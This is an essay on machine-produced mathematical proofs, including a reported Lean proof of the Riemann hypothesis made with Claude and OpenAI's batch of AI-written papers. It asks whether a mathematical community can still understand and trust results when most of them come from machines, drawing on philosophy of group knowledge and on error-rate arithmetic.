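According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), Alpöge admits in his four-page note that he has limited mastery of some of the mathematics, above all higher-rank automorphic forms, which are functions with an unusual amount of symmetry. The article also describes one idea that he credits to Claude. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, which carry such functions from one setting to another, and Claude suggested making the chain's length the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument. Alpöge understood enough of the proof to single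 out that choice, and he had steered the work towards the approach that succeeded. He seems to have understood much more than someone who knows only that Lean accepted the files, but he could not yet have passed Tao's test.

Other mathematicians disagreed about whether Alpöge should have waited. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects reactions from several newspapers and magazines. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about understanding why, which the code does not explain. Tao was milder and pointed out that there was at least a human author to consult.

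Some of the alarm was about a figure of 250,000 pages, but on 23 November Alpöge explained that he had meant it as a joke, so nobody will have to spend thirteen years reading. He did admit that the Lean code contained a lot of what he called garbage, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, a summary of a *WIRED* article. In the same article, Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, predicted that his colleagues could get a readable version below 10,000 pages and possibly below 1,000.

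#### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof's code by deleting whatever the final theorem did not use. This removed only about 8% of it, and the trimmed version never compiled. They did learn how the proof is structured, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The final argument is 6.6% of the code, and the rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories not yet in Mathlib.

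Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic got much further by rewriting the proof. Sernau says that he replaced defined terms with their definitions, which turned the files into one long, flat argument. He could then see which steps were repeated in different files and merge them before reorganizing the argument. In some places he needed new mathematics. The new version avoids the original's detour through material connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a separate question in number theory.

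The short version compiles on an ordinary computer in an hour or two, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful one. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Rubinstein finished checking the short version on 26 November and found no errors. Sernau had changed parts of the argument, so the short version is strictly speaking a second proof, and a reader who masters it will not have learned exactly what Alpöge and Claude did.

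The team also published a version for readers, with explanations and a guide to the files. It has about 300,000 lines of code, roughly four times as many as the compact version, which is some evidence against using length alone to measure how easy a proof is to understand. Claude wrote all the code and explanations in both versions, while people suggested directions. When the proof was released, no mathematician had read all of it.

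#### The first human accounts

By the end of November, ten days after the release, people could outline how the proof works. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein had explained the basic argument in fifteen steps. The argument connects the primes with theta functions and with elliptic curves, which are given by cubic equations. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. The conflict between these two properties leads to the exponent 1/2.

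A much older argument about primes, dating back to Pafnuty Chebyshev in the nineteenth century, shows how such a conflict can be useful. The number of ways to choose 10 things from 20 is 184,756, which equals 20 × 19 × … × 11 divided by 10 × 9 × … × 1. The primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 appear in the top, and nothing in the bottom can cancel them, so 184,756 is divisible by all four. It is also less than 4¹⁰, because 4¹⁰, or 2²⁰, is the number of ways to choose any number of things from 20.

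The same holds for any *n* in place of 10. The number of ways to choose *n* things from 2*n* is divisible by every prime between *n* and 2*n*, and it is less than 4ⁿ. If there are *k* such primes, their product is more than *n*ᵏ, so *n*ᵏ is less than 4ⁿ. This puts an upper limit on *k*. For *n* = 1,000 the limit is 200, and the true number is 135. The Riemann proof uses far more complicated objects and reaches a far sharper conclusion, but someone who knows Chebyshev's argument can see why divisibility and size might give information about primes.

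People need more than an outline to understand a proof. Rubinstein's 265-page draft left thirteen statements unproved. Two longer accounts try to cover everything. One project has published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared 1,155. Both let readers follow the argument step by step and compare it with the code. But AI models did much of the writing, and Root.cz reports that no independent person had reviewed either account in full.

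On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to zeta functions of certain larger number systems. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and that it takes three theorems from the literature as axioms. Someone still has to check that these match the published versions. If the extension holds up, a person or a machine has applied the proof's ideas to a new problem before any mathematician is known to have read the whole proof.

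There is also a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it a few hours after Alpöge's proof, and Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it. Masullo is in the opposite position to Alpöge, because he can presumably explain his argument but nobody has yet established that it is right.

### Why the delay varies

Tom Hales was in Masullo's position for years. In 2004 the *Annals of Mathematics* stopped its review of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, with the chief referee 99% certain it was correct. Hales told *Nautilus* that after living with the proof every day, "it had all become very obvious to me." He and his collaborators finished the formal verification in 2014. A mathematician can thus understand their own computer-assisted proof long before anyone verifies it. Whether understanding or verification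 comes first depends on who did the work and which kind of check is available.

When verification has come first, understanding has followed days to decades later, and proof length explains less of the difference than one might expect. The Riemann code was far longer than the Robbins proof, yet specialists could outline its argument within ten days. They had AI models to help them read it, an author to ask, and a strong reason to drop other work. Most of the October results received none of the attention given to the zeta function.

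Some of the delay between proving a result and understanding it is a matter of choice. In August, while looking into the Riemann hypothesis, Claude found a lesser result about the zeta function. Anthropic says that Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied it to understand what was new and how it related to earlier work, while Claude and another employee formalised it in Lean. OpenAI had done something similar in May with its model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture that a grid is close to the best way to arrange points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements that do much better, and OpenAI released the disproof with a commentary by several mathematicians, so readers had an explanation from the first day.

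The commentary also shows that experts may find less in a proof than they feared or hoped. Timothy Gowers, who co-wrote it, was worried when he first heard of the disproof because he thought an AI had done something no human could do. He was reassured to learn that it had found a counterexample, which he thought a computer could do by trying many things until it got lucky. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the work has already inspired further developments, so a construction found by luck can still be useful to others.

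Avigad told Nautilus that mathematicians who want more than the right answer look for "the things to take away." He thinks Hales's proof supplied some, and he mentions later work by Maryna Viazovska on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. That connection seems loose, since her proof relies on special functions and does not go through cases as his did. The four-colour theorem may have no short explanation. A simple statement need not have a simple reason, and nobody has found one for this theorem in fifty years of looking. The Riemann proof seems to contain an idea that people can state and try elsewhere. Lean would have verified the proof even without such an idea, so people have to study a verified proof for a while before they can tell whether it is worth studying longer.

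## What it means for a community to understand a body of knowledge

A mathematician who mastered a new paper every week for fifty years would master 2,600 papers, far fewer than mathematicians publish in a single year. No one has ever understood all of mathematics, let alone all of science, so a collapse in a community's understanding would mean that, for more and more of the results in use, nobody alive could explain why they hold.

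Individuals have given up much understanding before without causing such a collapse. For example, few researchers now do their statistical calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni point out that when people stopped doing such tasks, the understanding usually passed to specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whom others could still question.

### Who understands a result

Any number theorist can explain why there are infinitely many primes, but often only a handful of people understand a newer result. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that some areas of mathematics have fewer than a dozen researchers.

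For some results, different people understand different parts and nobody understands the whole. Buzzard told Live Science that some papers with twenty authors are like this, and that he thinks this is fine. There are also results that nobody understands at all. These probably include many of OpenAI's October theorems, which Lean has verified but no specialist has studied.

The number of people who understand a result can grow or shrink. In the 1960s Gregory Freiman studied the sums you get by adding every pair of numbers in a set. Ten random numbers usually give about fifty different sums, but the even numbers from 2 to 20 give only 19. Freiman proved that any set with so few sums must lie inside a larger, very regularly spaced set. Gowers says in Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023) that the proof was so hard to understand that nobody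 was absolutely sure it was correct, which limited its influence. In the 1990s Imre Ruzsa found an elegant new proof of the same theorem, which many more people could explain. A community can also lose its understanding of a proof when the last people who understand it die without having taught it to anyone.

### Hardwig on trusting other people

A field can know a result even if most of its members could not explain it, because people get most of their knowledge by trusting others. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He argues that his belief is still rational if he has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to hold it, even if he could not follow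 that person's reasons. Hardwig struggled with first-year calculus and doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity, but he thinks he is right to believe the theory.

But trust adds no evidence. The case against a quack cancer cure is no stronger after a patient learns that her doctor has read the studies. Hardwig concludes that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. Asking for a second opinion only makes the chain longer. People who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder beliefs than those who defer to experts. He admits that if the experts disagree, a layman may have no rational way to choose between them.

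Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who measured how often a beam of light produced particles containing a charm quark. About fifty physicists spent some fifty person-years just collecting the data, and the team identified 47 of these events in it. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it.

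Hardwig then describes a chain of five people, whom we can call Ana, Bo, Cy, Dee and Eli. Ana knows one fact and Bo knows another. Cy takes Ana's fact on trust and works out what follows from it. Dee takes Bo's fact and Cy's conclusion on trust and sees that together they imply a theorem. Eli hears the theorem from Dee. Hardwig asks whether anyone knows the theorem, and leaves readers to choose between two answers. Either Dee and Eli know it "vicariously", without having all the evidence, or only the community of five knows it.

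Nobody in the chain fully understands the theorem. Dee can explain the last step, but she has to refer questions about the earlier ones to Bo or Cy. Still, people can get every question answered if they know whom to ask. As a graduate student, Thurston found the same arrangement among his colleagues.

### When a group understands

In *Group Understanding*, Boyd (2019) asks whether a group can understand something that none of its members does. One simple account is that a group understands something if most of its members do. Boyd's counterexample is two historians, Celine and Tamika. Celine thinks invading tribes were the main reason Rome fell, and Tamika thinks it was corruption. Either cause alone would have brought Rome down, so each historian partly understands why it fell. But they cannot agree on an explanation, so Boyd denies that the pair understands why Rome fell.

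Counting votes is not a reliable way to tell whether a group understands an explanation. Suppose an event had two causes, and three people study it. One person recognises only the first cause, another recognises only the second, and the third recognises both. A majority recognises each cause, which suggests that the group has the full explanation, but only the third person could give it.

Boyd therefore prefers an account on which a group can understand more than any of its members. But understanding requires grasping how the reasons support the conclusion, and it is unclear what it would mean for a group to do this if no member does. Boyd compares group understanding to several people using a rope to pull a friend out of a river when none of them could hold him alone. On this account, a group grasps an explanation if the reasons are somewhere in the group and its members rely on one another,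 knowing that they have a common goal and could not reach it separately.

Boyd illustrates this with two garages whose mechanics are equally skilled. At one, the specialists in engines, brakes and wheels trust one another and pass cars along in order. At the other, they work in isolation and keep rechecking each other's work. Both garages generally fix the cars. But if a noise comes from the brakes and the wheel alignment together, only the first garage is likely to be able to tell the owner the cause. Boyd says the first garage understands the problem although no single mechanic does.

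The reliance has to be mutual. If one student does all the work on a group project, the group does not understand it, even though that student does. In a large laboratory, people may rely only on their immediate team, and Boyd considers this enough if the teams rely on one another.

One might object that the understanding the first garage produces belongs only to whoever hears the full explanation. Boyd replies that the garage can handle problems that none of its mechanics could handle alone, so the understanding must belong to the group. Whether a community understands a result depends less on who is right in this dispute than on whether someone with a question can get an answer.

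Boyd's account also shows how a group might know something without understanding it. In an example from LSE's *Who Knows?*, a mathematician proves that parallel universes exist if a physicist's interpretation of string theory is correct. The two never discuss their work, and an assistant who understands neither part combines their results in a draft and publishes it. LSE says the team knows that parallel universes exist. By Boyd's standard, the team does not understand why they exist, because the physicist and the mathematician do not rely on each other and cannot explain how their results fit together.

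Boyd accepts that a group's state of mind cannot be completely separate from its members' states of mind. Heidari and Mohseni take this as a warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. They require that people share the understanding among them and that the community as a whole can check and contest it. This suggests a workable rule for cases where different people understand different parts of a result. The community understands the result if someone can explain each part and someone can also explain why the parts are enough. Without the second condition, a part could be missing and everyone might assume that somebody else understood it.

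### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification of finite simple groups has one of the largest proofs in mathematics. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are products of primes. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) suggest that the proof may be the first example of mathematics on this scale, and they are studying the roles of trust and consensus in it.

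The plan is to suppose that some finite simple group is missing from the list and to study the smallest missing one. Any smaller simple group inside that group must be on the list, which reveals a lot about the group's structure. The proof then divides the possibilities into cases and shows that none of them can produce a new group. One case, groups with an odd number of elements, took Walter Feit and John Thompson 255 pages in 1963. Someone working on another case could use their theorem without knowing its proof, much as a brake specialist relies on a colleague who knows engines.

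In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced that the proof was complete. But one case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on a long unpublished manuscript that turned out to be unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. For about twenty years, anyone who followed Hardwig's chain of trust through this case would have reached a manuscript that did not contain the evidence.

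Mathematicians now accept the classification theorem, and many of them can describe the plan of its proof. Far fewer can explain the individual cases in detail, and someone who was 25 in 1975 is now about 76. Younger mathematicians have little incentive to learn the proof, since they can cite the theorem without reading it and are unlikely to make a career out of proving it again. Different people now understand different parts of the proof, but there could therefore come a time when nobody understands some of those parts, even without any new machine-written results.

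Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out in the 1980s to prevent this by writing a shorter, more unified proof in a single series of books. Mathematicians had discovered the groups piecemeal while they were writing the first proof. Now that the whole list is known, the new books can establish the groups' properties once and use them throughout. The first volume appeared in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and the tenth in 2023, with more to come. Inna Capdeboscq has joined as a co-author on the later volumes. The books will make the proof much easier to learn, but the community will keep its understanding only if younger people read them.

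Machines could help keep the theorem reliable. Gonthier and his colleagues finished formalising Feit and Thompson's theorem in Coq in 2012, after about six years. More recently, UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reported that the company's AI agents had turned about 7,654 pages of reference material, much of it on algebraic geometry, into 16 million lines of verified Lean code. Length alone therefore no longer seems to be an obstacle, though the papers on the classification are probably harder to translate than reference material, because research papers leave more for the reader to work out. A formal version would still be valid after the last expert had died, but by then perhaps nobody could explain why the cases divide as they do.

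### Whether relying on AI is different

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters if a chain of trust ends with a machine. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) notes that her colleagues largely agree that scientists must trust one another when they depend on work they cannot inspect, and that people can only trust someone they can hold accountable. She worries that when an AI system's workings are unintelligible, no accountable person understands everything the system learned in training.

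Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that this is not a new kind of problem. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. He argues that scientists can rely on it without trusting anyone who understands its inner workings, as long as trustworthy researchers have tested it and convincingly shown that it is reliable for the purpose at hand. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, also disagrees with Koskinen, but because he thinks developers can be responsible for what an opaque system does. He adds that the conclusions of science done entirely by people are also somewhat uncertain.

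Heidari and Mohseni answer Ortmann by comparing an AI system with a human expert. When a biologist defers to a chemist, the community still has someone who understands the chemistry, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When no human understands an AI system's output, the community has no such person to question. Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they regard understanding as a separate aim of science.

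Ortmann seems to be right about when scientists may rely on a result. AlphaFold2 comes close to satisfying Hardwig's condition, since the chain ends with people who have compared its predictions with measured structures. But their evidence is about the system's record, which is more like a patient's evidence that her doctor is competent than the doctor's evidence about the disease. It gives a biologist good reason to use a predicted structure but does not help her explain why the protein folds that way. Scientists can rely on a prediction that their community does not understand, so Ortmann's argument does not show that the community understands it.

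Some philosophers separate a community's knowledge from its members' understanding. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, even though how it makes its predictions is opaque. The paper draws on Alexander Bird's view that a scientific community can know something that none of its members knows or believes. Heidari and Mohseni could accept much of this and still say that the community is missing something.

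One could also count AI systems as members of the group, since they can answer questions. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* suggests that only a "collective mind" that relies heavily on AI tools may one day fully understand the most sophisticated proofs. Heidari and Mohseni reply that even if AI systems were members of the scientific community, an understanding that stayed inside them would not be human understanding. Boyd's example of the group project also suggests that if a machine has done all the work on a proof, the people involved do not share in whatever understanding it has. But someone who learns from a machine's explanation may understand the proof as well as if a colleague had explained it.

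Ortmann and his critics disagree about whether it matters that nobody can explain AlphaFold2's results, though they could agree about what happens when scientists use it. Someone who cares only about reliable predictions will see little wrong with a system that makes them but that nobody understands.

### Counting the understood share

The understood share is the fraction of results in use that are verified and that living people understand. It depends heavily on what counts as one result and whether all results have equal weight.

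The share of a field's results that people understand depends on how the results are counted. The most obvious method is to count every result once, but a machine can divide a proof into any number of results. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems while formalising a theorem Wiles had already proved, and used 29,500 of them in the final version. Imagine a field with 1,000 results, all of which people understand. If someone adds 29,500 intermediate theorems that nobody has read, the understood share falls from 100% to 3.3%, although nobody has forgotten anything. Counting only the main results makes more sense, but people then have to agree on which those are.

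Another method is to weight each result by how many others rely on it. Consider a field with 100 results. People understand three old theorems and none of the other 97 results, so the understood share by number is 3%. Suppose that the proof of each of the 97 uses all three old theorems and also, except in the first of them, the result just before it. The proofs then use the old theorems 97 × 3 = 291 times and the newer results 96 times. The reliance-weighted share is

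291 / (291 + 96) = 75%

This field's members understand very few of its results but 75% of what its proofs use directly. That share might reassure someone worried about the foundations, but members usually couldn't explain a result chosen at random to someone who wanted to understand it.

The 75% counts only direct reliance. If result 50 uses result 49, which uses result 48, then a mistake in result 48 also threatens result 50. Counting these indirect links as well, the first of the 97 supports the 96 that come after it, the second supports 95, and so on, which makes 4,656 links in all. The old theorems still account for only 291, because each of the 97 already relied on all three. The understood share is now

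291 / (291 + 4,656) = 6%

Counting indirect reliance therefore makes a large difference when results form long chains. If 96 of the newer results had instead all used the first one and not each other, there would be no further indirect links, and the share would still be 75%.

Weighting by reliance also gives no weight to a result that no other proof has used yet. That is reasonable for a lemma that has no further use, but less reasonable for a new theorem that people wanted for its own sake, or for a treatment that many patients take but no later study builds on. The weighting could include uses outside the field, but someone would have to decide how to weigh a patient's use of a treatment against a citation.

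The remaining method credits people with every result explained by an idea they understand. If the idea behind one of the three old theorems also explains 37 of the newer results, the understood share by this count is 40%. This is fair when someone who has the idea could quickly explain each result, as with Avigad's proof about sums of two squares, which works for a family of similar theorems. It is too generous when the idea gives only the outline of a proof. Anyone who knows how to start from the smallest missing group knows the strategy behind thousands of pages of the classification, but could not explain most of them. There is also no standard way to count ideas, and somebody has to study the unread results to find out which ideas they use.

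None of these counts measures how secure the understanding is. A theorem that only one elderly expert understands counts the same as one that every student learns. A field could also report the share of results that at least five people understand, or the share that at least one person under fifty understands. For the classification, these figures might fall years before the overall share understood does, while the older experts still have time to teach someone.

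## Whether results can stay reliable while the understood share collapses

On paper, a field's understood share can fall almost to zero while its error rate stays low. The argument has three premises:

1. The number of results that experts must check to put a limit on the error rate does not grow with output.
2. People can keep the error rate low by rejecting or repairing batches that contain too many errors.
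3. The number of results people can understand grows more slowly than output.

The conclusion is that results can remain reliable while the share that anyone understands tends to zero.

The sampling premise is mostly arithmetic, since 300 clean checks put the error rate below about 1% whether there are ten thousand results or ten million. But this only works if the checkers notice errors, and the argument rests on the assumption that a field will still have people who can do so when they understand very little of its output.

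The premise about understanding is too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose people understand 200 results a year plus a tenth of whatever machines produce. When output rises from 1,000 results to a million, the number they understand grows more slowly, from 300 to 100,200. But the share they understand only falls from 30% to about 10%, and it stays near 10% as output keeps rising. For the share to tend to zero, the ratio of output to understood results has to grow without limit. With the premise strengthened in this way, the conclusion follows, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true.

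### Three hundred results a year

Suppose people study 300 results each year and find no errors. Suppose also, generously, that everyone who checks a result comes to understand it.

| Results per year | Share understood | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong results at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 3% | 1% | about 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1% | about 10,000 |

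The limit on the error rate hardly changes. It is slightly lower in the first row because 300 checks cover much of the 1,000 results.

These are shares of one year's output, and people would still understand older results. If a field starts with 20,000 results that people understand, and machines add a million a year, the understood share of all results is about 2% after one year and 0.2% after ten.

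One could object that most of the million results would never be in use and so would not count. Buzzard looked at 30 of OpenAI's October manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If the same proportion of the million were in use, including all 300 that people had studied, the share in the last row would rise from 0.03% to 0.13%.

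The number of results people understand in a year is the hours they spend studying multiplied by the results they understand per hour. The understood share stays stable only if this number grows as fast as output. If output doubled every year and study hours grew by 5%, people would have to understand about 90% more results per hour each year. If they understood 30% of the results when output was 1,000, they would have to work a thousand times as fast to understand 30% of a million in the same total time. Kogler and his colleague spent ten days on one proof. If they worked eight hours a day, that speed-up would reduce their time to less than five minutes.

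### Rejecting and repairing batches

Estimating the error rate does not remove any errors, so reliability depends on what people do with the estimate. Suppose a field accepts a batch only if a random sample of 300 results contains no errors. A batch with an error rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% passes 5% of the time. If half the batches are of each kind, the error rate falls from 0.55% among the results received to 0.16% among those accepted, but the field rejects about 60% of the output.

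This works only because some batches are better than others. If every batch has an error rate of 1%, so do the few that pass, and the field has discarded 95% of its results without making the rest more reliable. A company could also submit one poor batch after another until one passed.

Repairing faulty batches is more dependable. In some factories, when inspectors find a faulty item in a sample, they check the whole lot and replace every faulty item. If people could do the same with theorems, the average error rate after repair would never exceed about 0.12%, however bad the original batches were. At that maximum, though, 63% of the batches would fail, so someone would have to check nearly two-thirds of all output. Experts can't do that for a million results a year, so machines would have to do most of the repairs.

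Batch size also matters. Each batch needs its own 300 checks, so if output grows because a thousand companies each submit a batch, experts must make 300,000 checks. If the year's million results form a single batch instead, one error in the sample holds up all of them.

OpenAI's repairs in October followed neither scheme. The company found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that the sign error in one manuscript also invalidated a construction that the other two withdrawn papers depended on. The 14 revisions included clearer hypotheses and an updated citation, so some of those proofs may never have been wrong.

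Correcting only the errors that turn up barely changes the overall error rate, unless finding one error helps find others. In this case, a record of which papers used which was enough to find the other two faulty manuscripts from the first. Fakti reports that OpenAI intends to describe such dependencies better in future releases.

### Errors in chains of results

If a conclusion rests on 100 results instead of 50, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error rises from about 39% to 63%. The conclusion may still be true, because a flawed proof can reach a true theorem, but it would be poorly supported.

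To bring that risk down to 5%, the error rate would have to be about 0.05%. Showing this with a random sample takes about 5,800 checks that find no errors, or 58 for each result in the chain. The sampling premise therefore needs qualifying: although the sample does not have to grow with the number of results, it must grow with the length of the chains if people want to rely on the final results.

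The 63% figure holds only if errors are independent, and Jeannot argues that in automated research they will not be. The systems that propose, test and review a result often share an underlying model and training data, so they may make the same mistakes. For a given error rate, shared mistakes make any one conclusion safer. In the extreme case where the 100 results are either all right or all wrong, the risk is 1% instead of 63%. But when something does go wrong, many conclusions fail together.

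A random sample still measures the overall error rate when errors cluster, as long as the checkers do not miss the same kinds of errors as the systems. Jeannot also warns that developers will train new models on flawed results. If he is right, the error rate measured this year may understate next year's.

With complete machine checking, the risk of error does not compound along a chain of results if Lean checks the whole chain together, because Lean accepts the final theorem only if every step holds, down to the axioms. The intermediate theorems need not mean what their names suggest, since the proof uses them exactly as written. People only have to check that the final statement, and the definitions in it, match what they intended.

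The chain of proofs must have no missing steps. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and everything that depends on that step is then unproven too. In August, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, and Quartz (2026) reports that the files contained no "sorry". OpenAI says that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its own prices. Neither the cost nor the labour of checking seems to be a serious obstacle for results like these.

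Formal checking no longer protects against error once someone restates a formal theorem in prose and builds an informal argument on it, because each restatement may be wrong. Most of the October results never had this protection. Sutherland expects the majority to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Drugs and predicted materials cannot have this protection because no program can check them down to the axioms.

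### Whether AI explanations speed up understanding

Tao expects an era of "proof abundance", in which machines produce verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, and publish them faster than mathematicians can integrate them into the field. There are early signs of this. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan (2026)* noted in September that, as far as its author knew, nobody had read all 166 pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of abstracts for the October release.

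AI models can also write explanations, which might help people understand more results per hour. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) tested one way of doing this with 16 computer science students. Their system translates a written proof into Lean, runs it on numbers the reader chooses, and shows which steps depend on which. Each student spent 15 minutes studying one pair of theorems with this system and 15 minutes on a different pair with a written proof and a chatbot.

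One of the theorems was that *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. For *n* = 1 it gives 24 + 1 = 5². In the proof, the outer two factors multiply to *p* = *n*² + 3*n*, and the inner two to *p* + 2. The whole expression is then *p*(*p* + 2) + 1, which equals (*p* + 1)².

When asked how the theorem might generalise, a student who had used the chatbot thought one would always add 1, while a student who had used the new system saw that the added number depends on the spacing between the multiplied numbers. With a spacing of 2, for example, one adds 16, and 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 = 11².

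On questions like this, the students averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the new system and 1.67 with the chatbot. They did no better with the new system at putting the steps of a scrambled proof in order. Since the time was fixed, the higher scores are some evidence of faster understanding. But the students had AI help in both conditions, so the experiment does not show how much AI adds to a good textbook.

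The proofs were also a few lines long, and the system works only for simple algebraic ones. It had trouble when the Lean proof used a different argument from the written one, as OpenAI's Lean proof did for Navier–Stokes. Even if a 55% higher score meant that people understood 55% more results per hour, and the gain carried over to research, it would offset less than one doubling of output.

*ReLay (2026)* is also encouraging. Its 50 lay readers scored better on comprehension when they could question an AI system about research and get a personalised summary. Those summaries averaged 285 words, compared with 398 for human-written ones, though the conversations also took time.

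Other experiments have found that AI help gets in the way of learning. In one, 104 people had an AI assistant for five reading-comprehension problems and then did three more without it, while another 97 did all eight alone. The paper's title, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), gives its overall finding. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance later understood it less well, were worse at debugging, and had not saved much time.

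How the AI help was designed probably explains some of the disagreement. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) contrast a study in which students did worse on their own after unrestricted use of AI with one in which a structured AI tutor improved learning. They conclude that neither result holds for AI assistance in general. A widely cited 2025 paper that claimed large benefits for students has also been retracted, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

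None of these experiments involved experts reading new research, and what experts say about AI-written papers is mixed. Tao finds that these papers often dwell on trivial points and rush through, or even obscure, the most original part of the argument, though he expects the writing to improve considerably. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

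There may also be a limit to how much any explanation can help. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* that AI models may use concepts for which people have no counterpart. This is still a hypothesis, and it concerns what happens inside a model, whereas a proof has to be written in symbols that people can at least follow one step at a time. The more immediate limit is that an expert with five minutes per result has little time to read even a good explanation.

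### Shorter proofs and more general ideas

People could also understand more results if the proofs were shorter. *ProofOptimizer (2025)* describes an AI model that simplifies Lean proofs. The model cut proof length by an average of 87% on one set of competition problems, 57% on a harder set, and 49% on another AI system's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. If reading time fell in proportion to length, people could read almost eight times as many proofs from the first set and twice as many of the Olympiad solutions. But it probably doesn't, since the version of the Riemann proof meant for readers is longer than the compact one.

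Machine-written proofs seem to have room for shortening. One way to shorten a proof is to prove a repeated piece once and reuse it. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the saving possible this way, compared with 73% for Mathlib's. If a proof of 1,000 steps could shrink to 600, it would have 876 steps at OpenAI's rate and 708 at Mathlib's. Aryal also found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. But OpenAI's proofs are longer mainly because they use more of Lean's automated tools, and a reader can often skip what those tools produce.

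Shortening a proof helps only until it reaches its shortest readable form, while output can keep growing. If people understood results ten times as fast, the understood share at a million results would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but the next tenfold increase in output would bring it back down. The same is true of any improvement in explanations that eventually levels off.

A general idea could do more, because there is no fixed limit to how many results it covers. Avigad's proof about sums of two squares, for example, covers a whole family of theorems, so someone who understood it could explain a thousand of them even if a machine published each one separately. In a field with a million new results a year, 300 such ideas, each covering 1,000 results, would keep the understood share at 30%.

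The October release looks different, with about two manuscripts for each group of results and groups from many branches of mathematics. The groups may still share ideas that nobody has noticed, but someone would have to find them.

Tao describes this work as the last stage in the life of a theorem, when mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one and connect it to its neighbours. He considers it the slowest stage and the one AI can speed up least, because it requires broad agreement among people. Physicists hope for something similar, and *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport (2026)* suggests that working with a machine-made proof may help people construct a simpler one. In both cases people must study the original results first, so the general ideas come after the output they are meant to cover.

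Machines may also make the ideas in a proof harder to recognise. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving (2026)* compared AI-written proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with the originals, based on which earlier propositions each proof used. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to Euclid's, and differences were more likely for more complex propositions. Someone who knows the human proof of a theorem therefore can't assume that a machine proved it the same way.

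### Which premises carry the argument

The argument is valid if output outgrows understanding without limit and if repairing errors does not take more expert time as output grows. It depends mostly on these two premises. The third premise, about sampling, is the easiest to defend, as long as the checkers are competent.

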